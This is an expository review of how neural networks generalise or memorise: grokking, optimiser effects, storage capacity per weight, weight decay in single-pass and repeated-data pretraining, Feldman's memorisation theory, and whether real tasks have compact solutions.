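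Training with the Adam optimiser produced neurons pointing in three directions and a bent boundary. Vasudeva and colleagues proved the difference for a version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, assuming unlimited data and a simplified loss. Adam also did better than stochastic gradient descent on several benchmarks with misleading features, including the bird photographs. But it did not restore the curved boundary in the crescent experiment on gradient starvation, so it does not always prevent networks from learning shortcuts.

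Rich training can also produce a collection of separate skills. Nam and colleagues compare a linear model with a two-layer one in which each skill's strength is the product of two weights. Suppose one skill is ten times as common as another, and both start at a thousandth of their final strength in the two-layer model. When the common skill reaches 90% of its final strength, the rare one is at 21% in the linear model but only 0.25% in the two-layer model. After calibration on the first skill, a model of this kind closely matched the order and timing with which a real ReLU network learned the multitask sparse parity problems. Each skill is a ready-made feature in the model, so the model can explain why skills arrive one by one but can't show whether a network could merge them.

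### How the optimiser changes the solution

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed and too little by the solutions they find. The architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and the optimiser helps determine which of those training can reach. One of their examples is addition, where they want a network to find an algorithm that works for any numbers, not a shortcut that works in a limited range. They doubt that more data alone would achieve this.

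To study forgetting, they trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how weights affect one another's gradients, forgot less than those trained with Adam or ordinary gradient descent, and their internal activity varied in fewer directions. This shows that optimisers can change a network's internal organisation, but the experiments did not test whether any network learned an algorithm.

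They also suggest scaling each weight's update by a power of the weight's size. Small weights then stay near zero unless changing them would greatly reduce the loss, which favours solutions with few active weights. Weights in the one-line network grow in the same compounding way. This compounding could remove surplus rules, but it could equally strengthen whichever heuristic was strongest early in training.

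Gradient descent pauses at saddle points between simpler and more complex solutions. Muon is an optimiser that strengthens the weaker directions of each update, and Dragutinović and colleagues attribute its speed to avoiding these saddle points. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that this depends on batch size. A simplified Muon learns different features in parallel when each update uses all the data, but the noise from small batches can make it learn stronger features first. Findings from full-batch experiments may therefore not carry over to ordinary training.

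### One algorithm in circuits of different sizes

Optimisers can also change how many neurons carry out the same algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31. They measured each neuron's credit as the size of the gradient on its incoming weights, then rescaled these gradients, without changing their direction, so that every neuron in the first hidden layer got equal credit.

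With ordinary Adam and weight decay, the solution used the equivalent of about 154 of the layer's 256 neurons, judged by the size of their outgoing weights. With equal credit it used about 254. Both networks added angles on circles, although test accuracy was lower with equal credit (97.6%, compared with 99.8%). When a network was switched to equal credit after it had grokked, the existing solution spread over most of the layer within 300 epochs.

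The balance between credit and weight decay explains this. When a neuron gets too little credit to offset the decay, its outgoing weights shrink. Rescaling each neuron's decay without changing the gradients spread the solution just as widely, so weight decay doesn't always favour a circuit with few neurons.

The spread-out solution held up better when neurons were randomly deleted, while the concentrated one had unused neurons that helped it learn a new task. After learning addition, the concentrated network took 640 epochs to learn subtraction, compared with 1,540 for the spread-out network and 1,410 for a network trained from scratch. By description length, though, both solutions are close to the same general algorithm, because the extra neurons repeat the algorithm's formula, so the number of active neurons is a poor guide to whether a network has learned one procedure or many rules.

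*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar separation by varying the size of the starting weights. On addition modulo 113, networks that grokked and networks that generalised without delay learned the same kind of frequencies, but those that started with small weights could be much more compressible. When weight decay was also stronger, 95% of the weights could be deleted for a 5% drop in accuracy. The neurons in that case were much less sharply tuned to single frequencies, so the most compressible network did not have the cleanest version of the algorithm. Compressibility showed no relationship with the estimated learning coefficient.

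The learning rule can determine whether a network learns a general algorithm. Sager and colleagues found that networks trained on only the sign of each gradient memorised their training pairs but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. In the experiment with three clusters, however, a sign-based rule produced the better solution, so neither rule is better for every task, even when both fit the training data.

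### Which regime language models train in

Large language models probably learn features during pretraining, but the evidence is mostly indirect. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. When Chizat and colleagues forced image networks into lazy training, the networks' accuracy fell to a level that some classical linear methods could match. Baherwani and colleagues found sudden changes in attention in Pythia models, which also suggest feature learning because a model that stayed close to its linear approximation could hardly undergo them.

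*Feature Learning Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) describes earlier work in which a learning rate too large for the initial curvature of the loss pushed networks out of the lazy regime, and they then settled in a flatter region.

Theory for transformers is less advanced. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) derives how error falls with computing power, but its bounds apply only while the weights stay close to their starting values. The paper acknowledges that feature learning could make the error fall faster, but leaves a full analysis to future work.

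A model can also be partly lazy and partly rich. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum that depends on the overall size of the starting weights and their relative size in different layers. A language model might reshape its features for common patterns but handle rare tasks by slightly adjusting features it already has, which would tend to produce heuristics. However, Llama's periodic neurons suggest that training built features suited to adding small numbers.

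## Model capacity, data and single-pass pretraining

The networks that grok modular addition train on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, while a language model usually trains on most of its pretraining text only once. Training only once removes the main benefit of memorising, because a stored answer lowers the loss only if the same example appears again.

### What fresh examples reward

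In a single pass, every batch is new to the model, so the training loss measures how well the model predicts unseen text. Each update still makes the current examples more probable, but later batches reinforce only the part of the weight change that also helps on other text. The first stage of grokking, in which training accuracy is perfect and test accuracy is at chance, therefore can't occur, and there is no complete set of stored answers for a general circuit to replace.

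Heuristics also do well under these conditions, because a rule that helps on one example in ten lowers the loss on new text, even if a general algorithm would lower it further.

A single pass through the data discourages memorisation only when the possible inputs greatly outnumber the examples, because the same facts and sums can recur in text that never repeats. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum of two numbers below 100. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would see 15 million such sums, or each of the 10,000 possible sums about 1,500 times, so a lookup table would work well. A table would be useless for sums of two six-digit numbers, because there are 810 billion possible pairs.

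### How much a model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured storage by training small transformers on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. No rule can predict random tokens, so a model can do better than guessing only by storing them. The number of bits stored is the strings' total information minus the bits needed to encode them using the trained model's predictions.

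As the researchers added strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off in proportion to the size of the model, at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 complete strings. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage. These figures are lower limits on what the models can store, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

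At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues cite a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much. The model could store about one bit for every 520 tokens. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the models trained on random strings, which had at most about 20 million weights, but it would have to be too low by a factor of hundreds for the model to be able to store most of its training data.

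They then trained models on real text, counting information as memorised only if the trained model predicted the text better than a reference model trained on much more data. The loss on unseen text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. They call this change "grokking", but they were comparing models trained on different amounts of data, not following one model over time. They suggest, as "one theory", that a model with no room to store individual examples has to share information between examples, which leads it to generalise.

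### Generalising with room to spare

A lack of capacity to memorise the training data can't be the only reason networks generalise. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on half of all pairs in modular division. Using random labels, they measured a capacity of only 0.785 bits per weight, so the figure of 3.6 is not a universal constant. For a modulus of 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, so a network with around 55,000 weights should have been able to memorise them. Networks somewhat larger than that still generalised without any delay.

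Song and Ye explain this by comparing how fast networks memorise with how fast they generalise. For each network size, they measured how many epochs it took to fit random labels and how many it took to generalise on real division. By their fitted formula, memorising takes about 37 epochs when the data fill a tenth of the network's capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. Small networks generalise before they have time to memorise, while larger ones memorise first and show the delay characteristic of grokking.

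Across ten moduli, the network size at which the two speeds crossed almost perfectly predicted how the moduli ranked by the size at which grokking began, though grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than the crossing point. With moduli of 193, 197 and 199, which give more answers to memorise, there was no network size at which all ten runs showed a delay. A larger dataset therefore slows memorisation as well as raising the norm of the memorising solution, the effect described in the account of the critical dataset size.

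This comparison probably matters more for single-pass training than total capacity does. Even when the random labels filled only 2% of a network's capacity, it needed about 15 epochs to memorise them. A network of this kind could not store much in one pass, whatever its capacity.

### What scarce capacity selects

A model that can't store all of its training text can retain only some of the information in it, but this limit need not favour algorithms. Suppose an exact algorithm for some task takes 5,000 bits and a narrow rule takes 500. The table gives the share of cases each kind of solution can cover with a given amount of storage.

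| Bits available | Rules that each cover half of the remaining cases | Rules that each cover 1% of cases | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 4% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 10% | 100% |

If a few cases account for most of the task, four rules cover 94% of it and leave 3,000 bits free, so a model with many other tasks to learn would probably do better with the rules. If the cases are equally common, the four rules cover very little and the algorithm is a much better use of 5,000 bits. Scarce capacity therefore works against long lists of rare rules, but it can favour a short list of common ones over an algorithm. The table also assumes that training makes the best use of capacity, which gradient descent may not do.

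### How many tasks it takes to learn a general method

Carroll and colleagues used an in-context regression problem in which every sequence is new but the tasks, each a set of eight coefficients, come from a fixed list. The model can either store the list or learn ridge regression, the general method.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of tasks in the pretraining list. With up to about 64 tasks, their transformer matched the method that stores the list and did badly on new tasks. With longer lists, it moved towards ridge regression. They then increased the number of sequences per task to see how further training would change the model. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra data moved it away from ridge regression. Above the threshold, the extra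 data moved it closer, although storing the list would have given a lower training loss.

Limited capacity does not seem to explain the switch. The transformer had 8 layers and a width of 128, which implies roughly 1.6 million weights. At 3.6 bits each, they could hold about 5.7 million bits. A list of 32,768 tasks has 262,144 coefficients, which leaves more than 20 bits per coefficient, although the model would also need some weights to use the list. Widening this model did not move the threshold, but making a smaller model wider or deeper raised it. Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the model might be using a blurred copy of the list, and found that it did better on new tasks than the best possible method of that kind.

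Two further results suggest that training can produce a general method without an enormous variety of tasks. The threshold only doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Weight decay lowered the threshold, but it also made the model's predictions worse.

### Predicting the switch

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed a formula for when a transformer uses a stored list and when it uses a general method. One of their tasks involves urns with different mixtures of coloured balls. The model sees a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next. It can work out which of the training urns the draws probably came from, or it can simply count the colours so far, which works for any urn. Their formula gives the logarithm of the odds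 in favour of the stored list:

γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK.

- N is the number of training steps.
- ΔL is how much lower the loss is with the stored list than with the general method.
- ΔK measures how much more complex the stored list is. The researchers compressed the code and data for each method, raised the two file sizes to a power β and took the difference, multiplied by a constant.
- α, β and γ are fitted to the model's behaviour.

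As in the free energy, complexity matters most early on and loss matters more later. The model switches from the general method to the stored list when the two terms are equal, at N = (ΔK/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α)). For example, if α is 0.5 and a longer list of tasks doubles ΔK and halves ΔL, the ratio is four times as large and the switch happens at an N 16 times as large.

With only these three constants, the formula closely predicted the transformers' outputs on the urn, regression and classification tasks, including at training times and list lengths not used in the fitting. In regression it explained 97% of the variation on average. Wider models switched to the stored list more readily, and their fitted β was smaller. Extra capacity may therefore weaken the preference for simple solutions.

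Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens in very long training. In the urn task, even models trained on many urns drifted slowly towards the stored list. On this view, the threshold is only the point beyond which the switch takes longer than anyone has trained a model. Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold after quadrupling the training time of their smaller model, but the formula allows for much longer delays. The two groups' evidence also comes partly from different tasks, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

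In practice, both accounts predict that a model trained on enough different tasks will use the general method for a very long time. Neither covers the case where the alternative is a good set of heuristics. Such a set need not grow with every added task, so task diversity disfavours it much less. Wurgaft and colleagues also specified both methods in advance, so their formula predicts which one a model will use, but not whether training could find a compact method in a messier problem. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks.

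### Weight decay in a single pass

In the efficiency account, weight decay helps a general circuit replace stored answers, but it seems to do something else in single-pass language modelling. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text. Even without weight decay, the gap between training loss and loss on unseen text was close to zero, so there was little overfitting to prevent. Models with weight decay still reached a slightly lower training loss.

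Their explanation is that weight decay raises the effective learning rate by keeping the weights small. To test this, they trained a model without weight decay and adjusted its learning rate so that the ratio of step size to weight norm matched a run with decay. The two loss curves then matched throughout training. This worked only with 32-bit numbers. In the 16-bit format that developers commonly use, the run without decay diverged, so weight decay also keeps training stable.

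Weight decay reduces the loss only slightly, and the benefit depends on the settings. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that models with a billion weights, trained on a single pass through 96 billion tokens, gained nothing from weight decay and learned faster without it. In D'Angelo and colleagues' experiments, the advantage appeared only towards the end of training, as the learning rate fell.

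These results are evidence against the idea that weight decay makes language models compact in the way it does in grokking, but they don't rule it out. Heuristics and algorithms can both predict unseen text well, so weight decay could merge several rules into one without changing the gap between training and test loss. Two models with matching loss curves may also have different internal mechanisms, and D'Angelo and colleagues did not look for circuits.

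### Repeated text

Weight decay matters much more when a model goes over the same text several times, as developers increasingly do because computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models and found that repetition adds a penalty to the loss. Its simplest form is

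P × R × N/U,

where R is the number of passes after the first, N is the number of weights, U is the number of different tokens and P is a fitted constant. Doubling either the model's size or the number of extra passes doubles the penalty, while doubling the amount of text halves it. In a single pass R is zero, so there is no penalty however large the model is.

Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. The stronger decay raised the loss in single-pass training at every compute budget, so it helps only when text repeats enough. With 250 million unique tokens and a large compute budget, the best recipe under strong decay was a model with one billion parameters trained for six passes, which reached a loss of 3.01. Under standard decay, the best recipe was a model three times as large trained for two passes, which reached 3.14.

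Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that even stronger weight decay worked best for large models trained on 200 million tokens. The best value rose from 0.8 for a model with 150 million weights to 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion. With standard weight decay, the largest model did worse than a model less than half its size, but with the tuned values, loss fell steadily as models grew.

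Strong weight decay may recreate some of the conditions of a single pass, in which only widely useful patterns last. At the learning rate that Kim and colleagues used for their largest model, a decay of 3.2 shrinks a weight by 0.32% per step, so a weight that the gradient does not reinforce loses most of its value in about 300 steps. At a decay of 0.1, this takes about 10,000 steps. The gradient reinforces details of one document only when that document is repeated, but it reinforces a pattern found in many documents much more often.

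Xu and colleagues found that strong weight decay lowered the loss of a 257-million-weight model trained on 100 million repeated tokens from 3.88 to 3.42. Also training models with random input tokens hidden lowered the loss further, by up to about 0.03 for larger models. They proved, in a simplified model, that hiding inputs makes a network rely less on details specific to one context. The tokens whose predictions improved most were often common ones, such as "and" or a comma, that followed a rare name or messy web text. About 63% of them continued a word or part of a word. This looks like better use of ordinary statistical patterns, with no sign of a new general algorithm.

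*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that batch size, which earlier work had mostly neglected, also affects how low the loss can go on repeated text.

Kim and colleagues also found that capacity did not limit their models' performance. Averaging the logits of three separately trained models, each with 300 million weights, gave a lower loss than they estimated for a single model of unlimited size. They suggest that each model tends to learn only some of several useful features, so the models complement one another. When they trained one 300-million-weight model to imitate a group of eight, it kept 83% of the group's advantage. A single model could therefore represent a better solution than ordinary training had found. C4, the premise that small downhill steps can reach the compact solution, fails here, although the better solution may be a richer set of features rather than a compact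 algorithm.

### Is there grokking in pretraining?

If a model's loss is almost the same on training text and on new text, the model as a whole can't be grokking. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, accept this but argue that grokking happens locally, at different times for different groups of data. They studied ten saved versions of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights that saw most of its training text about once. They counted text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low, and matched groups of this text with similar benchmark questions on mathematics, code, common sense and science. Accuracy on the questions jumped some time after the loss on the matching text had levelled off, and the delay was longer for text that took the model longer to learn.

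Changes inside the model support their argument better than these jumps do. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the model's choices of experts for different texts in the group became more alike, except in the last layer. The more alike these choices were, the better the model did on benchmarks, with an absolute correlation above 0.9 in all four subject areas. Training loss predicted benchmark performance poorly. This is what one would expect if the model were replacing separate mechanisms with shared ones after the loss had stopped falling.

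There are several reasons to doubt that this is grokking. Li and colleagues point out that in a single pass, the loss on a text can become low before the model has seen it, and so before the model could have memorised it. They also selected questions that the model answered correctly from some checkpoint onward and grouped them by that checkpoint, so each group's accuracy had to jump there even if the model was improving gradually overall. The delay is more informative, but solving a mathematics problem is harder than predicting text about mathematics, so one would expect it to come later anyway. The correlations use at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily over training will correlate. Texts that share experts could also be sharing heuristics.

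A more direct test would compare accuracy on questions from the training data with accuracy on new questions of the same kind. In grokking, accuracy on the training questions rises long before accuracy on the new ones.

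## Whether real tasks have compact solutions

A network may accumulate special cases because training fails to find a compact solution, or because the task has none. The argument that gradient descent favours compact algorithms assumes that a short procedure covers every case of the task. Modular addition has such a procedure, which is partly why researchers chose it. In many other tasks, a short procedure covers only some of the cases, or hardly any.

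### Rules and exceptions

The two-part code splits the description of a task into rules and whatever the rules leave unexplained. Addition, English spelling and capital cities split very differently:

| Task | Full table | Rules | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113, 12,769 pairs | 87,000 bits | Under 100 bits | 0 |
| English spelling, 20,000 words | 60,000 bits | 5,000 bits | 12,500 bits |
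| Capitals of 195 countries | 1,200 bits | Almost none | Almost 1,200 bits |

The spelling figures are illustrative. They assume eight plausible spellings per word and rules that get 92% of words right. Marking the other 1,600 words as exceptions takes about 8,000 bits, and choosing among the seven remaining spellings for each takes another 4,500. The 92% is roughly realistic, since a more regular spelling system that the linguist Axel Wijk proposed in 1959 leaves 90% to 95% of words unchanged. Some exceptions follow other rules. "I before e, except after c" fails on "weigh", "neighbour" and "seize". A further rule about the long "a" sound covers the first two, but people have to memorise "seize".

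The 1,200 bits for capitals cover matching each country to a capital on a given list. Names like Mexico City save a few bits, but no rule leads from Australia to Canberra, so a network that stores this table has not missed a better solution.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define the split for a learner with limited computing time. Among programs that run within the limit, they choose the one that minimises its own length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using it. They call the program's length the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining bits its time-bounded entropy. A frequently recurring fact belongs in the program, because storing it once takes fewer bits than encoding it each time. Epiplexity therefore counts useful tables as well as rules.

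According to Finzi and colleagues, the epiplexity of a typical dataset is orders of magnitude smaller than its unpredictable part, but it usually grows with the dataset because more data reveal more intricate patterns. If one short program captured everything learnable, this growth would soon stop.

The split also depends on computing time. A pseudorandom number generator can stretch a short seed into a million bits. The generator and the seed are a short description of those bits, but a learner that can't break the generator has to treat nearly all of them as random. In Conway's Game of Life, a less extreme example, a few rules determine which cells on a grid live or die at each step. A learner with unlimited time can apply those rules directly, but one with less time does better by learning which shapes emerge and how they move and interact, even though this can take a longer program than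 the rules. So even if the world follows short laws, the best model that a network has enough computing time to run may be a long list of regularities.

### When the best learner has to memorise

Storing a fact that appears only once in the data saves no bits, but it can improve predictions on new data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, calculates how much accuracy a learner loses by not storing such facts. In the model, each class contains many types, just as photographs of birds show many species from many angles. The learner does not know how common each type is and often can't predict a type's label before seeing an example of it.

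Suppose a learner sees 1,000 examples. Half of all cases belong to 500 uncommon types, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. Another tenth belong to 10,000 very rare types, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. On average, 184 of the uncommon types and 99 of the very rare ones appear exactly once in the training data. Memorising the 184 examples raises accuracy on new data by 18.4 percentage points, and memorising the 99 adds only 0.1. But the learner can't tell whether a type it has seen once is uncommon or very rare, so it has to memorise all 283 examples to get the 18.4 points.

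Feldman's theorem generalises this. A learner's error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least τ for every once-seen example it fails to fit, where τ is the expected frequency of a type that has appeared exactly once. In the example above, τ is about 0.00065. Feldman also works out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. In that case, τ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their type. Failing to fit any of these would add about 8 percentage points of error (0.17 × 0.47), or about 7 if the learner guessed among ten classes and was sometimes right.

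A network can fit an example without memorising it. Feldman measures memorisation as the probability that a network labels an example correctly after training on it, minus the probability that it does so after training without it. When a network learns addition modulo 113 from 3,830 pairs, each pair appears once, but the circle procedure would give the right answer for any of them even if that pair were left out of training. Memorisation is necessary only when the answer can't be worked out from the rest of the data. Feldman gives two reasons this can happen. The true rule may be very complex, or a simple rule may exist but be too hard to compute from the data. In the second case, the best practical learner memorises even though the task has a compact solution.

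The theorem also covers some wrong labels. A learner should fit an example it has seen only once, even if the label may be wrong, as long as that label is still the most likely one. But when many labels are wrong, memorising can make a model worse, as the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on images. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of each dataset and compared networks that had seen a given image with networks that had not. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images.

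That difference is modest, but a second test was more specific. If the theory is right, memorising an unusual training image should mainly help with the few test images that resemble it. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. Of the 1,462 test images in these pairs, 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image. In CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, removing the training images in such pairs cut accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%, and the paired test images accounted for nearly all of the drop. They found only 35 such pairs among handwritten digits, which vary much less.

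The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so they are better evidence of how people collected the data than of rare types. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same series. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) reports a similar result for text. On three language tasks, removing the most memorised examples hurt test performance markedly more than removing random ones.

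These experiments show that memorising helps the networks that researchers train now. They can't show that the memorised images follow no rule, because the score depends on the learner. A network that had learned more about birds might recognise an unusual bird in a photograph it hadn't been trained on.

### One connected structure or many clusters

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, asks how much of a task one function can cover. Brill models possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid. Two neighbouring points share a bond if the same function gives the right answer for both, and chains of bonds join points into clusters. A network can only memorise a point that has no bonds, because learning other points doesn't help with it.

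Brill assumes that the bonds are random, because a general-purpose learner's input format has no special relation to the structure of the world. Percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies such random connections, predicts a sharp threshold. In 100 dimensions, each point has 200 neighbours, and the threshold is reached when about 1 in 199 of the possible bonds is present, so that each point has roughly one bond on average.

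- Below the threshold, the data form many separate clusters. Close to it, their sizes follow a power law, so the tenth-largest cluster is about a hundredth the size of the largest. Each cluster needs its own function, and a network does best by learning the largest first. Brill identifies these functions with the quanta of the quanta model.
- Above the threshold, one giant cluster dominates, and a single function describes most of the task.

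Even in the second case, the network in Brill's model approximates the function piece by piece rather than learning a compact algorithm, and its error depends on the cluster's dimension. For a ReLU network, halving the error on a typical four-dimensional cluster takes twice as many adjustable units. Far above the threshold, the giant cluster has all 100 dimensions, and halving the error takes 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as many. Brill suggests that the datasets people choose to learn from lie near the threshold, since data far below it allow hardly any generalisation and data far above it are too hard to learn. Language may lie below it, given the variety of tasks it covers and an earlier finding that word meanings form nearly disconnected clusters across many languages.

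If this is right, a language model accumulates separate functions because its data consist of separate pieces. There is still little evidence for it. Brill tested the theory on simulated clusters and, instead of a neural network, used a method that predicts from the nearest known point. The theory gives an exponent of 0.5 for how fast loss can fall with more data, while the two fits to DeepMind's Chinchilla models gave 0.28 and 0.37. Brill takes the gap as a sign that language models could use data more efficiently, but it could also mean the theory is wrong about text.

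The model also excludes tasks like modular addition, because their input symbols correspond directly to the mathematics. It therefore can't explain why networks find a general algorithm for them, and it leaves open how much of language is like these tasks.

### Composed programs or combined heuristics

Zach Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* takes a more optimistic view of real tasks. By a program, Furman means a solution made of simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs. The argument that learnable tasks must have such solutions runs as follows:

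1. An arbitrary function of many inputs is hopelessly large. With 20 inputs and ten levels for each, it has 10²⁰ separate values.
2. Networks of practical size nevertheless learn functions of thousands or millions of inputs, so those functions must have some special structure.
3. The likeliest structure is composition. If a reasonably small circuit of logic gates can compute a function, so can a reasonably small network. The known functions for which shallow networks need exponentially more units than deep ones are typically built up step by step.

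Furman also cites an experiment in which the same image network generalised from real labels but could only memorise random ones. The difference must come from the data, since nothing else changed.

The second step is sound, but the third is weaker, as Furman partly concedes, because the proofs rule out arbitrary functions without establishing which structure replaces them. Brill's model offers an alternative. Its clusters have only four dimensions near the threshold, however many inputs there are, so a network can learn them piece by piece without a step-by-step program. A program in Furman's sense can also be very long. For example, a circuit that looks up 195 capitals consists of simple pieces with few inputs, and it grows with every country added.

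A short program also isn't enough to make a task learnable. In the discussion below the essay, Furman points out that gradient descent can't efficiently learn pseudorandom functions, although a large enough network could implement one. A commenter recalls an experiment in which a network had to compute the parity of the answers to several simple image questions. The network stopped learning at around four questions when it was trained only on the final answer, but it managed up to 20 when the intermediate answers were added as targets.

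The 2024 post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* sets out the "heuristics hypothesis", which holds that combined heuristics are a useful model of everything a network computes. Its author also believes, less confidently, that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them is enough for human-level AI and beyond. Heuristics here are simple, local functions, including logical operations, arithmetic and lookups, whose outputs later layers can use. This definition is much broader than a rule that adds points to an answer. It even covers column addition, because a few logical operations compute each digit and carry.

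The two views overlap so much that they share an example. Furman cites a unit in an image network that detects dog heads by combining detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. One of the post's examples of a heuristic is a rule that raises the score for "dog" when ears and a snout are present. The mechanism is the same, and the disagreement is about whether many such mechanisms amount to one short procedure. In an image network they probably don't, because each new kind of object needs its own combination of detectors, even though the combinations share some of them.

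The heuristics view is weakest at explaining modular addition, Furman's clearest case. One can describe each neuron as a simple function, but that doesn't explain why all the neurons follow one formula, or why that formula gives correct answers on thousands of unseen pairs.

OthelloGPT is harder for the program view to explain. This network predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, seemingly using a large set of heuristics. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Because this rule is short, the task can't explain the accumulation of heuristics, but the architecture might explain at least part of it. A network that cannot run the same neurons on every square needs separate copies of the rule for up to 60 squares and eight directions, so some of the heuristics may be the same rule repeated for different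 squares and directions. If so, they should follow a common template.

Both sides can explain unfavourable evidence. Furman compares interpretability researchers to neuroscientists who disable transistors in a games console's chip and see no program, though the chip is running one. The heuristics post acknowledges that simple heuristics are easier to find than complicated structures, which biases the evidence, and that a big enough bag of heuristics can describe any computation. Its hypothesis also predicts that people will be able to understand the individual heuristics, which is easier to test.

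### Shared procedures and stored facts

A third possibility is that networks learn compact procedures and apply them to large stores of facts. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, built a small example in which a network received three images of handwritten digits and had to output the digits' sum. They then added images of ten characters from other writing systems, gave each an arbitrary value from 0 to 9, and included each image exactly once in training. At test time, the network had to add up inputs containing two of these characters, a combination it had never seen.

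| Network | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separate processing, built-in sum | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separate processing, learned two-layer combination | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Images mixed from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The first two networks memorised each character's value from a single example and could then use it in new sums. Strong weight decay damaged this ability, although the training loss rose only slightly, from 0.0004 to 0.0245 in the first network. Weight decay helps a network replace stored answers with a rule in modular addition, but it can also remove facts that no rule could supply. The third network also fitted its training data but failed the test with or without weight decay, which shows how much the result depends on architecture. The first network's adding procedure was built in, so the second is better evidence that training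 can combine a learned procedure with memorised facts.

Suppose a network has to apply ten operations to 200 items whose properties are arbitrary. It could learn 2,000 separate answers, or 200 facts and ten procedures. Several kinds of evidence would help to show which it had done:

| Evidence | One compact program | Many narrow rules | Procedures with stored facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training needed for a new item | None | Some for each operation | One fact serves all ten operations |
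| Effect of removing one part | Errors on most inputs | Errors on one group of inputs | Errors on one item in every operation, or on one operation for every item |
| Growth as items are added | None | Up to ten answers per item | One fact per item |

The networks that processed each image separately pass the first test, though for only one operation. Llama's arithmetic with months also fits the last column, since the model applies its ordinary adding mechanism to the months' numbers. The test that removes parts may be hard to carry out, because the facts need not be stored separately. Feldman and Zhang froze the features of a fully trained CIFAR-100 network and retrained only its last layer on subsets of the images. In that setup 38 images counted as memorised, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Most of the memorising had already happened in the earlier layers, which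 also compute the features that all the images share.
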